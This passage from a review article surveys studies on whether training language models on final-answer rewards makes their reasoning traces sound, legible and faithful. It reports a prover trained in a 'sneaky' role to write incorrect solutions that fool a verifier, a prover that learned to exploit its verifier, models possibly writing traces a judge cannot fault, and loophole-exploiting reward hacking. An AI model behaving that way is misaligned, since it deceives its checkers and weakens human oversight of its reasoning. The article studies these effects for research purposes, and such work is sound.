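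Later work gives reason to take the warning seriously. In *ProcessBench* (2024), 3.5% of solutions with correct final answers contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on the harder MATH dataset, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and, as mentioned earlier, 51.8% on Omni-MATH. So on hard problems, judging solutions by their final answers produces many misleading labels for a reward model. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares reward models trained on people's step labels with models trained on labels made by continuing a solution from each step and checking the final answers. The models trained on answer-derived labels were significantly worse at locating wrong steps, despite having more training data.

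The finding that both kinds of feedback do about equally well on answers didn't last either. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 step labels on solutions to MATH problems. When their process-supervised reward model picked the best of many attempts, it chose a correct answer on 78.2% of test problems, while an outcome-supervised one did only slightly better than majority voting. The researchers attribute the difference from the earlier result to scale, since a small amount of step feedback performs about as well as a large amount of answer feedback, and more step feedback performs better. They did not train the solution-writing model with reinforcement learning, and they scored the chosen solutions by their final answers, so their work doesn't change the earlier results on trace errors. More recent experiments replace the human labels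 with written rubrics.

### Solutions that people struggle to check

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the second early experiment, which tested whether training on answers makes solutions harder for people to check. The OpenAI team also used grade-school maths, with models from the GPT-4 family. The starting model had been lightly fine-tuned on maths text, including human-written derivations. The team trained it with PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives, and rewarded only correct final answers.

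The model became much more accurate. Its solutions also grew longer, because it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though their answers were still correct.

To measure the effect on readers, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, without scratch paper or a calculator. The researchers asked them to be lenient about language and focus on the maths. Each contractor saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training. The team excluded four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements.

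The contractors could reliably judge whether the starting model's solutions were correct. They were slower and less accurate on the trained model's solutions, and OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a human check is most useful.

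This is the clearest early evidence that training on answers can damage legibility, because it compares a model with its own starting point and uses human readers. But three features of the design could have exaggerated the damage:

- With 45 seconds per solution, a longer text is harder to check even if every line is clear.
- Kirchner and colleagues define a correct solution by its final answer. If they scored the contractors the same way, anyone who rightly rejected a correct answer with faulty steps would have been marked wrong.
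- They used only problems on which a model produced both correct and incorrect solutions. As a model improves, those may be harder problems.

### The cost of legibility

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to make the solutions easier to check, again without step labels. They used a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The verifier first learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover is then instructed at random to be "helpful" or "sneaky". When helpful, it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and when sneaky, for incorrect solutions that do so. The verifier's next round of training includes the sneaky solutions, so the prover has to find new ways to fool it.

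After several rounds, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's. But according to OpenAI, the helpful prover's accuracy improved only half as much as it did with training on answers alone. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for training on answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

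The game's results also depended on the size of the verifier. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate but poorly legible solutions. When the team dropped the prover's two roles and rewarded it only for a high score from the verifier, the prover learned to exploit the verifier, and contractors became no better at judging its solutions. This last finding and the evidence that people found sneaky solutions harder to catch in later rounds both come from a pilot with ten raters. Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed because the raters saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or tired along the way.

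In both experiments, a grader trained on answer labels scored the text itself. Uesato and colleagues didn't need an adversary, perhaps because choosing the best of 96 attempts for a few rounds optimizes against a grader much less than thousands of PPO steps do.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the loss of accuracy from training for legibility, because the same text had to serve as the model's working and as an explanation for the reader. They suggested training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite its solution for readers. Kim and Lee built such a system with a seven-billion-parameter model. In their small rerun, a solver trained only on answers scored 57.0%, a solver trained with the original game scored 22.3%, and a separate translator that rewrote the first solver's work scored 56.9%. Kim and Lee observed that the rewritten solutions became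 shorter and more structured, but they did not test them on people.

A translator avoids the tax by leaving the original trace unchanged. Its translation is enough for a reader who wants a checkable argument for the answer. It doesn't help a reader who wants to know how the solver reached that answer, because the translator is rewarded for keeping the same answer and convincing the verifier, not for reproducing the solver's steps. The original game also inspired Yu and colleagues' sufficiency test, which applies to the trace itself.

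### From short solutions to long traces

The solutions in both experiments were usually a few lines long. Of the 12 reasoning models that Roytburg and colleagues tested, even the one with the shortest traces averaged 686 tokens per trace, and the one with the longest averaged roughly 4,000 words. A person reading 240 words a minute gets through about 180 words in 45 seconds, so Kirchner and colleagues' test, applied unchanged to such traces, would mostly measure their length.

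Trace error doesn't carry over well either, because a longer trace has more chances to contain a mistake. If each step independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, about 10% of ten-step solutions would contain an error, compared with 87% of 200-step ones. Current models also try approaches, notice mistakes and start again. Under the DeepMind grading rules, a step that has to be undone counts as a major mistake, so a trace that recovers from a false start would fail even if its final argument is sound. A modern version of the measure would have to separate abandoned steps from those the answer depends on.

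The training differs too. Expert iteration and GRPO both treat solutions with correct final answers alike, whether or not the reasoning is sound. But GRPO also learns from solutions with wrong answers and typically runs for far more updates, so the size of the DeepMind effects is a poor guide to current training. OpenAI's PPO baseline is closer to current practice, and its text became unintelligible only late in the run. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped earlier and kept a less accurate but more legible model.

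The point about how training starts probably transfers best to other models. Like the few-shot models, DeepSeek's R1-Zero began reinforcement learning without first imitating worked solutions. Many other models begin with imitation, so results from one kind of start may not hold for the other.

Few studies have since asked people to judge reasoning traces from modern models, and their results are mixed. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 100 people rate reasoning on questions about overlapping events. Each person saw five examples of one type of trace. Raw traces from DeepSeek-R1 scored about 3.3 to 3.5 out of 5 on most questions about clarity and completeness, while short traces generated by an algorithm scored between 4.5 and 4.9. Readers also found the R1 traces more mentally demanding (4.65 out of 5,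 against 2.31). Most of the questions about events need only one or two facts, so long exploratory reasoning was bound to score poorly against a short derivation. The study has no traces from before R1's reinforcement learning, so it can't show that the training caused the difference.

A weaker model can replace the human reader, as the verifier did at OpenAI. Roytburg and colleagues gave small models progressively longer portions of a reasoning model's trace and measured how often they reached the right answer. More accurate reasoning models tended to produce slightly less useful traces (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked eleventh for usefulness. However, DeepSeek-R1 was also among the most accurate, and it ranked third. These models differ in size, data and training, so the correlation is weak evidence about the effect of rewarding answers.

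One small study does compare the same model before and after training, and its result suggests the opposite. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) showed 20 volunteers pairs of traces about people's risky choices, one from the original model and one from the version trained with reinforcement learning. The final predictions were removed so that the volunteers would judge only the reasoning. They tended to find the trained model's reasoning more reasonable. However, they were choosing the more convincing of two texts and had no list of errors to check against, so their preference is better evidence of readability and persuasiveness than of validity.

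## The same model before and after training on answers

Twenty volunteers can compare only a few traces. Researchers can use judge models to grade many more of the same model's steps before and after training, and these comparisons are the most direct evidence of how rewarding answers affects the steps. The largest of these studies grew out of a dispute about whether this training teaches a model to solve any problem that it couldn't solve before.

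Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave each model many attempts at every problem and measured Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts reaches the correct answer. With one attempt, the trained models did better than their base models, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. For example, 450 steps of GRPO raised a seven-billion-parameter model's Pass@1 on new competition problems from 10.2% to 28.3%, while its Pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

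Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning paths already exist in the base models and that training only makes the rewarded ones more frequent, which is the pure reweighting described in the theory section. As further evidence, they showed that a base model assigns high probability to the text its trained version writes.

However, Pass@K counts a lucky guess as a success. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. Wen and colleagues, who proved the theorem about GRPO and sound traces, argued that base models catch up partly by guessing. They proposed a stricter metric, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if its answer is correct and its trace is sound.

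### How the two metrics work

Suppose a model produces G rollouts for a problem. Of these, c have the correct answer, and d have both the correct answer and a sound trace. Writing W(n, K) for the number of ways to choose K things from n, the estimates are

Pass@K = 1 − W(G − c, K) / W(G, K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − W(G − d, K) / W(G, K)

Each fraction is the chance that K rollouts drawn at random from the G all fail. Eight rollouts, of which 4 have correct answers and 1 has a sound trace, form 28 possible pairs. Six pairs contain only wrong answers, so Pass@2 is 1 − 6/28, or 0.79. Twenty-one of the 28 pairs leave out the sound trace, so CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 21/28, or 0.25.

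| K | Pass@K | CoT-Pass@K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Wen and colleagues also track d/c, the share of correct answers reached by sound reasoning, which is 0.25 here. For a single problem, CoT-Pass@1 equals accuracy multiplied by this share, so it rises with accuracy even if the share stays the same. Only d/c shows whether the reasoning behind correct answers is sound more often than before.

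*Reward Granularity in RLVR* uses "CoT-Pass@1" for ordinary accuracy, which requires only that a single sampled trace lead to the correct answer. Its figures are therefore not comparable with those of Wen and colleagues.

### A 32-billion-parameter model on competition problems

Wen and colleagues applied both metrics to Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, and to DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with a GRPO-style recipe called DAPO on about 17,000 maths problems with integer answers. Their judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that specialises in reasoning. It checked each solution three times, each time listing any errors and giving a verdict. The researchers calculated the results under three voting rules, which accept a solution if at least one, at least two or all three of its verdicts are favourable.

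In one of their examples, the judge rejected a trace that reached the correct answer through wrong counts. In this AIME 2024 problem, each corner of an octagon is coloured red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place where a red one had been. Qwen2.5-32B counted the suitable colourings separately for each number of blue corners. It got 20, 40 and 46 for two, three and four blue corners, but the true counts are 28, 56 and 22. Both sets add up to 106, so the final answer was still correct.

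The base model caught up with the trained one on Pass@K, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was wider on the 2025 exam, whose answers the model could not have memorised because the exam appeared after the base model's training data ended.

Training had little effect on two other benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, which contain mostly easier problems, because the base model could already solve most of them soundly within a reasonable number of attempts. It may also have seen some of them in pretraining. The trained model did no better than the base model on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with the training data, since Minerva includes many physics problems and answers that are not integers.

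The starting model also mattered. Wen and colleagues ran the same comparison on a seven-billion-parameter model that had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces before reinforcement learning. On AIME, reinforcement learning mainly improved Pass@1, and the models before and after it showed no clear gap at large K, even on CoT-Pass@K. They suspect the model had already learned from imitation most of what it could learn from answer rewards. In DeepMind's 2022 experiment, too, reinforcement learning on answers barely changed the trace error of a model first trained by imitation.

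### Did the stricter metric settle the dispute?

The lasting gap on AIME is consistent with the claim that training produces sound reasoning beyond the base model's reach, but training could also produce a large gap at K = 1,024 just by raising the probability of sound solutions that the base model already writes occasionally. For example, if a base model writes a sound solution to some problem once in 5,000 attempts and training makes that solution ten times as likely, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,024 attempts rises from 19% to 87%.

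Yue and colleagues had also checked whether the models were reaching correct answers by guessing. For the hardest problems each model could solve, those it got right in fewer than 5% of attempts, they read every correct-answer trace by hand. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that a model could guess without working, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The base models were evidently not relying on luck alone. But a problem passes this check if even one trace is sound, so the check doesn't measure what share of the correct-answer traces are sound.

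Checking by hand can also miss errors. Yue and colleagues print a solution from Qwen2.5-7B as an example of correct reasoning by a base model. After two failed attempts, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then computes 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel in a later subtraction, so the solution reaches the correct answer, 73, but is a false positive by the strict definition of soundness.

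Programming problems are a cleaner test, because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up at large K in code, as they do in maths. But Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The two groups tested different trained models, so some of their disagreement probably comes from training recipes rather than metrics. Yue and colleagues revised their paper in November 2025 without citing Wen and colleagues, so there has been no direct reply.

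This dispute matters less for the quality of the steps than it might seem from the two papers. Even if Yue and colleagues are right about what a model can eventually solve, training could still improve or worsen the reasoning in its typical correct solution. To find out, we need to track, during training, the share of correct solutions whose reasoning is sound.

### The sound share during training

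Wen and colleagues reran the DAPO recipe on Qwen2.5-32B and had the same judge grade rollouts from throughout the run. The run took over two weeks and reached about 44% on AIME 2024, somewhat below the 50% or more that the recipe's developers reported. They called a training problem easy if the base model solved it at least once in 64 attempts, and hard otherwise.

The average sound share among correct answers rose steadily on both easy and hard problems. The rise began early, and by step 20 the model was already producing more sound, correct solutions on AIME 2024, which was not in the training set. (Each step contains 16 updates to the model.)

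This is the best evidence so far that rewarding answers can improve the reasoning steps, since pure reweighting would have left the share of correct rollouts with sound reasoning unchanged on each problem. A changing mix of problems probably doesn't explain the rise. The share is undefined for a problem with no correct rollouts, and if such problems are left out of the average, the hardest ones enter it only late in training and would tend to pull it down.

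But accuracy improved faster than soundness. After 180 steps, the model solved most easy problems on nearly every attempt, yet the judge still found flaws in a substantial fraction of the solutions. After 400 steps, the median sound share was about 0.7 among problems the model had fully learned to answer, so on half of these problems the judge rejected roughly 30% or more of the solutions with correct answers. Some of the rejected traces may be incomplete rather than wrong, because the judge was also told to count missing steps as errors.

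More of the same training would probably not fix these traces, because GRPO provides no training signal when every rollout in a group reaches the correct answer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding only answers may leave no further chance to correct the flaws.

The average may also hide problems on which nothing improved. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to score traces with correct answers and found better reasoning on problems that the model had often solved before training. On problems it calls "unlearnable", reasoning quality did not improve during training, even when the training set contained only easier problems. In one example, the model began with a correct analysis, made serious mistakes when listing the possible cases, and still reached the correct answer. The paper interprets such traces as shortcuts that don't generalise.

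Wen and colleagues also tested the traces without a judge. They fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen2.5-32B on traces that reached correct answers at different stages of training, and measured each copy's accuracy on AIME. Copies trained on later traces scored higher, and a copy trained on traces from DAPO-Qwen-32B roughly matched that model's Pass@1.

This result shows that training did more than change the traces in ways that improve a judge's verdict. But it is weaker evidence of validity, because later traces were also better training data when the judge had found errors in them. Wen and colleagues take this to mean that even the flawed traces had improved overall. The copies may instead have learned useful habits from the traces, such as trying a second method, that don't depend on every step being right. Later traces may also cover harder problems, which could help a copy regardless of how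 sound the reasoning is.

### A small model on grade-school maths

Samineni and colleagues used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and easier problems, from GSM8K. They trained it with GRPO and had GPT-4o translate each solution into formal logic and label its errors. Their coherence measure counts a problem as a success if at least one of the model's solutions has the correct answer and no errors.

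They report two main results:

- On problems that only the trained model solved, about 85% of its solutions were error-free, compared with 0% for the base model.
- On problems that both models solved, up to 96% of the trained model's solutions were error-free, an improvement on the base model.

The jump from 0% to 85% in the first result exaggerates how much the model's reasoning improved. Samineni and colleagues check a trace for errors only when its answer is correct. The base model answered none of these problems correctly, so it would have scored 0% even if the only mistake in each trace had been in the last line. The 85% does reflect the trained model's reasoning, since the judge found no fault in the steps given for most of its newly correct answers.

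The second result is a valid comparison, at least when each model has one attempt per problem. With more attempts, a model still needs only one error-free solution, which favours the model that gets more answers right. Suppose the base model answers a problem correctly in 4 of 16 attempts and the trained model in 12, and half of each model's correct solutions are error-free. The base model then has a 94% chance of at least one error-free solution and the trained model almost 100%, although their correct solutions are equally good.

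Errors by the judge, GPT-4o, could also affect these results, since it agreed with human labels only 57.8% of the time. If it missed half of all flawed solutions and never rejected a good one, the true figures would be 70% and 92% rather than 85% and 96%.

Samineni and colleagues conclude that training improves local coherence, and they caution that this should not be mistaken for validity. That seems right. They also write that training improves coherence without necessarily producing correct solutions. Their experiment can't show this, because they count a trace as coherent only if its final answer is correct.

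### Which errors become rarer

Grading only correct solutions leaves out the traces in which most mistakes occur. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) looked at failed solutions. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on MATH, a set of mostly high-school competition problems, and sampled 64 solutions to each of 500 test problems. GPT-4.1-mini first checked whether a solution contained all the essential steps of a reference solution (the plan), and then whether the model had carried them out correctly (the execution).

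Even the smallest model usually had a valid plan. Execution was the weaker skill, and GRPO improved it at every model size, with a smaller effect on planning. Qin and colleagues then labelled the mistakes in solutions that had failed in execution:

| Type of mistake | Effect of GRPO |
|---|---|
| Elementary factual errors, such as giving a triangle six sides | Significantly fewer |
| Basic logical errors, such as contradictions and non sequiturs | Significantly fewer |
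| High-school-level factual errors | No meaningful reduction |

They conclude that training makes a model more consistent without teaching it new mathematics. This fits the theory that training on answers is more likely to remove an error the more often it leads to a wrong answer, but only when the model has a better alternative to reinforce. A model that usually writes that a triangle has three sides but occasionally writes six can learn to stop writing six. If it has the wrong formula for a harder topic, the right one may not appear in any of its rollouts.

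The reductions in the table are relative to the number of mistakes before training. Since the trained model fails less often, some of the decline must come from there being fewer failed solutions to count, and the table doesn't show that each remaining failed solution contains fewer mistakes. GPT-4.1-mini checked for errors that led to a wrong answer, so the study provides little evidence about harmless errors or false positives.

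Qin and colleagues offer an explanation for the change that matters for every comparison in this section. GRPO seems to make the model less likely to fail because of a chance word choice. Language models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called the sampling temperature (unrelated to β in the theory section) controls how much. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was much less accurate on easy problems at high temperatures, but after training the temperature hardly affected its accuracy on them. On one problem, the untrained model's chance of success depended on whether it wrote "unit" or "block", which meant the same thing there.

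Some of the improvement in the steps may therefore come from steadier sampling, and lowering the base model's temperature might achieve part of it without any training. Fewer slips help readers of the trace either way, but a before-and-after study that samples at only one temperature can't show whether the model reasons better or is just less erratic.

### Looking inside the model

A model that makes fewer mistakes after training may have become better at recognising them internally. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested this on OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, at 13 points during its training on answers. They took GSM8K problems the model had solved, planted an arithmetic error in an early step and had the model write the rest. The error either added 3 to a number, swapped the operation (a plus for a minus, for example) or changed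 the size of a result.

They then trained probes, simple classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input, to tell the corrupted solutions from the clean ones. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random corrupted example above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the first kind of error, the score stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 points, a spread smaller than the uncertainty in each measurement. Scores for the other two kinds of error were similarly flat.

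A flat line could mean that the method is insensitive, so Bangera and Gupta checked by training the same type of probe to tell early versions of the model from late ones. It scored up to 0.93 at the final answer but was close to guessing at the reasoning steps. They conclude that training changes how the model produces answers, but not how it represents errors in its reasoning.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3% during the period Bangera and Gupta studied, so there was little improvement to explain. The first version of the model they examined had already been trained for 200 steps, and in Wen and colleagues' run the written reasoning started to improve within 20, so they may have missed an early change. A probe also shows only that information is present in the activations, and the model could learn to use the same information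 better. Bangera and Gupta didn't grade the model's own written reasoning, so their finding doesn't conflict with the studies in which that reasoning improved.

Their paper gives a second reason to be careful with Pass@K. Unlike Yue and colleagues, they found that Pass@256 rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, and they take the high starting figure as proof that the model already had the knowledge. But they measured it on 128 problems, so the rise is three more problems solved. The starting figure also comes from a model that had already trained for those first 200 steps.

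### How far to trust the agreement

All three studies that compare detected errors before and after training found fewer errors afterwards, in models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The studies used three different judges, and one study examined failed solutions rather than successful ones. The clearest gains are in arithmetic and local logic. All three studies are about maths. On other kinds of task, Yu and colleagues found no general improvement in how complete the traces were or in how much the answers depended on them.

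A judge's errors distort the comparison less if its error rates stay the same before and after training. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of sound traces and 40% of flawed ones both times. If the true share of sound traces rises from 50% to 70%, the share it accepts rises only from 65% to 75%, so the improvement looks smaller than it is.

The judge's errors are more dangerous when they change with the model's style. Suppose that 60% of traces are sound both before and after training, and that the judge accepts all of these. If it misses 20% of the flawed traces before training and 50% afterwards, the reported share of sound traces rises from 68% to 80% although the true share hasn't changed. Wen and colleagues note that their result could mean that the model learned to write traces in which this judge can't find errors.

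Their three voting rules protect less against the judge's errors than they might seem to. If the judge misses a random 30% of flawed traces each time, requiring three favourable verdicts lets through only 2.7% of them. But if it misses the same 30% every time, all three rules let through the full 30%. Asking one model three times mostly removes random errors, and a different judge would be a better check on errors that the first judge repeats.

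CoT-Pass@K has another bias in favour of the trained model, which comes from flawed traces that the judge wrongly accepts. Suppose neither model ever solves a certain problem soundly, but in 1,024 attempts the base model reaches the correct answer 20 times and the trained model 500 times. A judge that accepts 5% of flawed traces would on average accept one of the base model's and 25 of the trained model's. At K = 32, the base model would then score about 3% on this problem and the trained model about 55%, although both should score zero. Wen and colleagues checked many verdicts by hand, but the checks they describe in most detail are of traces the judge had rejected, which don't show how often it wrongly accepts one.

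The sound share, d/c, avoids this bias because it divides by the number of correct answers. Training also looks least impressive on this measure, which improved slowly and was still around 0.7 on problems that the model had otherwise mastered. A stronger test would take problems that both versions of the model can solve and have people grade shuffled traces from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

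## Whether the steps are complete and whether the model uses them

A trace can be free of errors and still leave out most of the work or have no effect on the answer. A judge that only looks for wrong steps won't detect either problem. Yu and colleagues measured whether traces were complete (sufficiency) and whether they affected the answer (causal importance), before and after RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle. Their results are less encouraging than those from competition maths, where a judge found sound steps more often after training.

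### How the two scores work

The causal importance test, as described earlier, forces the model to answer from a shortened trace. Yu and colleagues cut the trace after every token, and each time they compare the probability p that the model gives to its eventual answer with the probability q that it gives after the full trace. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

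JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability p. The divergence is 0 when p and q are equal and 1 when one of them is 0 and the other is 1. The score is the average over all the cuts.

Suppose the probability is 0.05 for the first half of the trace, then jumps to 0.95 and stays there. The divergence is about 0.71 at every cut in the first half and 0 in the second, so the score is about 0.36. If the probability is 0.95 from the start, the score is 0, because the model would have given the same answer without writing anything.

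| When the probability jumps from 0.05 to 0.95 | Causal importance |
|---|---|
| Before the trace begins | 0 |
| After the first tenth | 0.07 |
| Halfway | 0.36 |
| After nine tenths | 0.64 |

The score therefore depends on both whether the model needed the trace and when it settled on its answer. A model that works out the answer in the first tenth of the trace and spends the rest checking it scores only 0.07, even though it needed that first tenth. Outcome rewards may encourage this pattern. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and found that words associated with checking became more common both before and after the answer first appeared. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) also notes that measures of a whole trace don't show how much the model depends on each step.

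*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses a similar test to detect cheating. It cuts traces short and flags a model as possibly having exploited a loophole if the model can earn its reward after very little reasoning.

The sufficiency score is 1 if the second model, here GPT-4o-mini, gives the same answer from the trace with and without the question, and 0 otherwise. The two answers have to match, but they don't have to be correct. The test can pass a trace with missing steps, but it can also fail one that doesn't repeat the data in the question. For example, "Transpose the matrix, then reverse each row" would fail, even though a reader who has the matrix could follow it.

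### Results on 40 tasks

The puzzles came from ReasoningGym, a collection of over 100 task types whose answers a program can check. Yu and colleagues mostly chose tasks that the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B could solve some of the time, so that it had room to learn. They trained it with GRPO on 20,000 examples of each task and allowed up to 1,024 tokens for the trace.

Training on answers had no consistent effect on causal importance or sufficiency. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. At the end of training, 18 tasks had a causal importance below 0.1. Scores before training mattered more. Tasks that started with high scores tended to keep them (the rank correlation between scores before and after training was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency), and tasks that started low rarely improved.

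Sufficiency and causal importance both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller accuracy gains. Across all 40 tasks, gains in accuracy correlated with gains in sufficiency (0.57), but their correlation with gains in causal importance was only 0.17 and not statistically significant.

After training, both scores rose on one kind of geometry problem and fell on the matrix task. In the geometry problem, the model has to find the point where a triangle's altitudes meet. After training, it wrote out slopes and line equations and calculated where the lines cross. In the matrix task, the model has to apply a list of operations to a grid of numbers, such as deleting a row or mirroring the grid. Its accuracy improved, but its trace shrank to a restatement of the operations, without any of the intermediate grids.

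The theory discussed earlier allows for both outcomes. Training on answers reinforces written working only if the working makes a correct answer more likely. If the model is just as likely to answer correctly after writing "I need to perform each operation step by step" as after performing the operations, the reward doesn't favour the working. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) gives another reason a confident model might not use its trace. When the model makes a mistake partway through, it may do better by returning to its first belief than by following the flawed reasoning.

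### Training the model without a trace

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could solve many of these puzzles without written reasoning. To check, they repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer immediately.

| Scores of the reasoning model after training | Its final accuracy compared with the direct-answer model |
|---|---|
| Both below 0.15 | 5.3 points lower |
| At least one higher | 18 points higher |

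The control is good evidence that the two scores measure something real, because it uses neither of them. When both scores were low, the trace didn't help accuracy and may have slightly reduced it. When at least one score was high, the model learned much more if it could write a trace.

However, the control shows only that the traces this model learned to write didn't help on the low-scoring tasks. Different traces might help, and the experiments with expert examples suggest that some do.

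### Other models and harder maths

The appendices cover three more models. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, most tasks ended with low scores on both measures. With Qwen2.5-7B, some tasks still had causal importance near zero, but sufficiency generally improved during training. Three sizes of Qwen2.5 are too few to establish a trend, but it would be risky to assume the 3B results apply to much larger models.

The smallest model also seems to have gotten worse on the geometry task. At first it explained what an altitude is, but later it wrote only that one should use the formula for the point where altitudes meet. The appendix attributes this to the 3B model, probably by mistake, since the main results show the 3B model improving on that task. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2-3B's entire trace on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, became "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt.

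Switching from GRPO to its variant Dr. GRPO made little difference on the five tasks where Yu and colleagues tried it. For three of the four examples they print, the traces from the two algorithms are the same apart from quotation marks.

On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, by contrast, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Yu and colleagues suggest that scores rise when problems are too hard to solve without better intermediate reasoning. But some of the rise in causal importance may come from the formula used to calculate it. A trace that raises the probability of the answer from 0 to 0.3 can't score above 0.17, while one that raises it to 0.95 can score up to about 0.85. A model that becomes more confident in its final answers can therefore score higher without using its trace any differently.

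The paper's example from MATH also shows that neither score measures whether the reasoning is valid. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3. The region is a square with area 4.5 and corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5). After training, the model instead described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), which also has an area of 4.5. Its trace is longer and more detailed than before and contains everything a reader needs to reach the answer, but the reasoning is wrong.

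### Evidence that training increases dependence on the trace

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about causal importance. They replaced a model's written solution with random reasoning and tested whether its accuracy changed. In a separate test, they added a wrong suggestion to the question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by an incorrect option. Ideally, replacing the reasoning changes accuracy and adding the suggestion doesn't.

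QwQ-32B, which Fu and colleagues describe as trained almost entirely with RLVR, met this standard on five of six maths and logic tasks. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct met it on three, as did a model of the same size trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces. These models differ in more than the use of RLVR, so Fu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO for up to 2,000 steps. They report that the dependence of answers on written reasoning improved consistently during training.

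The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Fu and colleagues test whether there is a statistically significant effect, which can be small. DeepSeek-R1 meets their standard on LogiQA, a reading-comprehension test of logic, even though random reasoning lowers its accuracy only from 80.7% to 74.0%. A model could pass this test and still score low on Yu and colleagues' measure. Fu and colleagues also chose their maths and logic problems because these require written reasoning, while many of the ReasoningGym tasks turned out not to.

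Difficulty probably explains much of the rest. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted an error in one step of a correct trace, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B's continuations followed the error to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and 40.9% of the time on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of more difficult reasoning tasks. Because the errors in the two sets were of different kinds, they also planted numerical errors in multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, and 64.5% of those continuations followed the error.

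When an error planted in the trace doesn't change a model's answer, the model may have ignored the trace, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it, which requires using the trace. Jia and Mu tried to separate the two cases with a judge model, but depending on its instructions, the judge classed anywhere from 4.0% to 89.2% of the continuations that didn't follow the error as ignoring it. The share of continuations that followed the error did not depend on the wording of the instructions, and two human annotators agreed on whether the error was followed in all 500 cases they checked.

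Yu and colleagues found that dependence on the trace rose most reliably during training where accuracy improved most. If dependence rises with difficulty, it might be expected to fall as training makes a task easier. The most likely explanation is that a very large gain on these tasks requires the model to learn a method it can carry out only in writing, while small gains can come from better guesses.

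### Starting with a few expert traces

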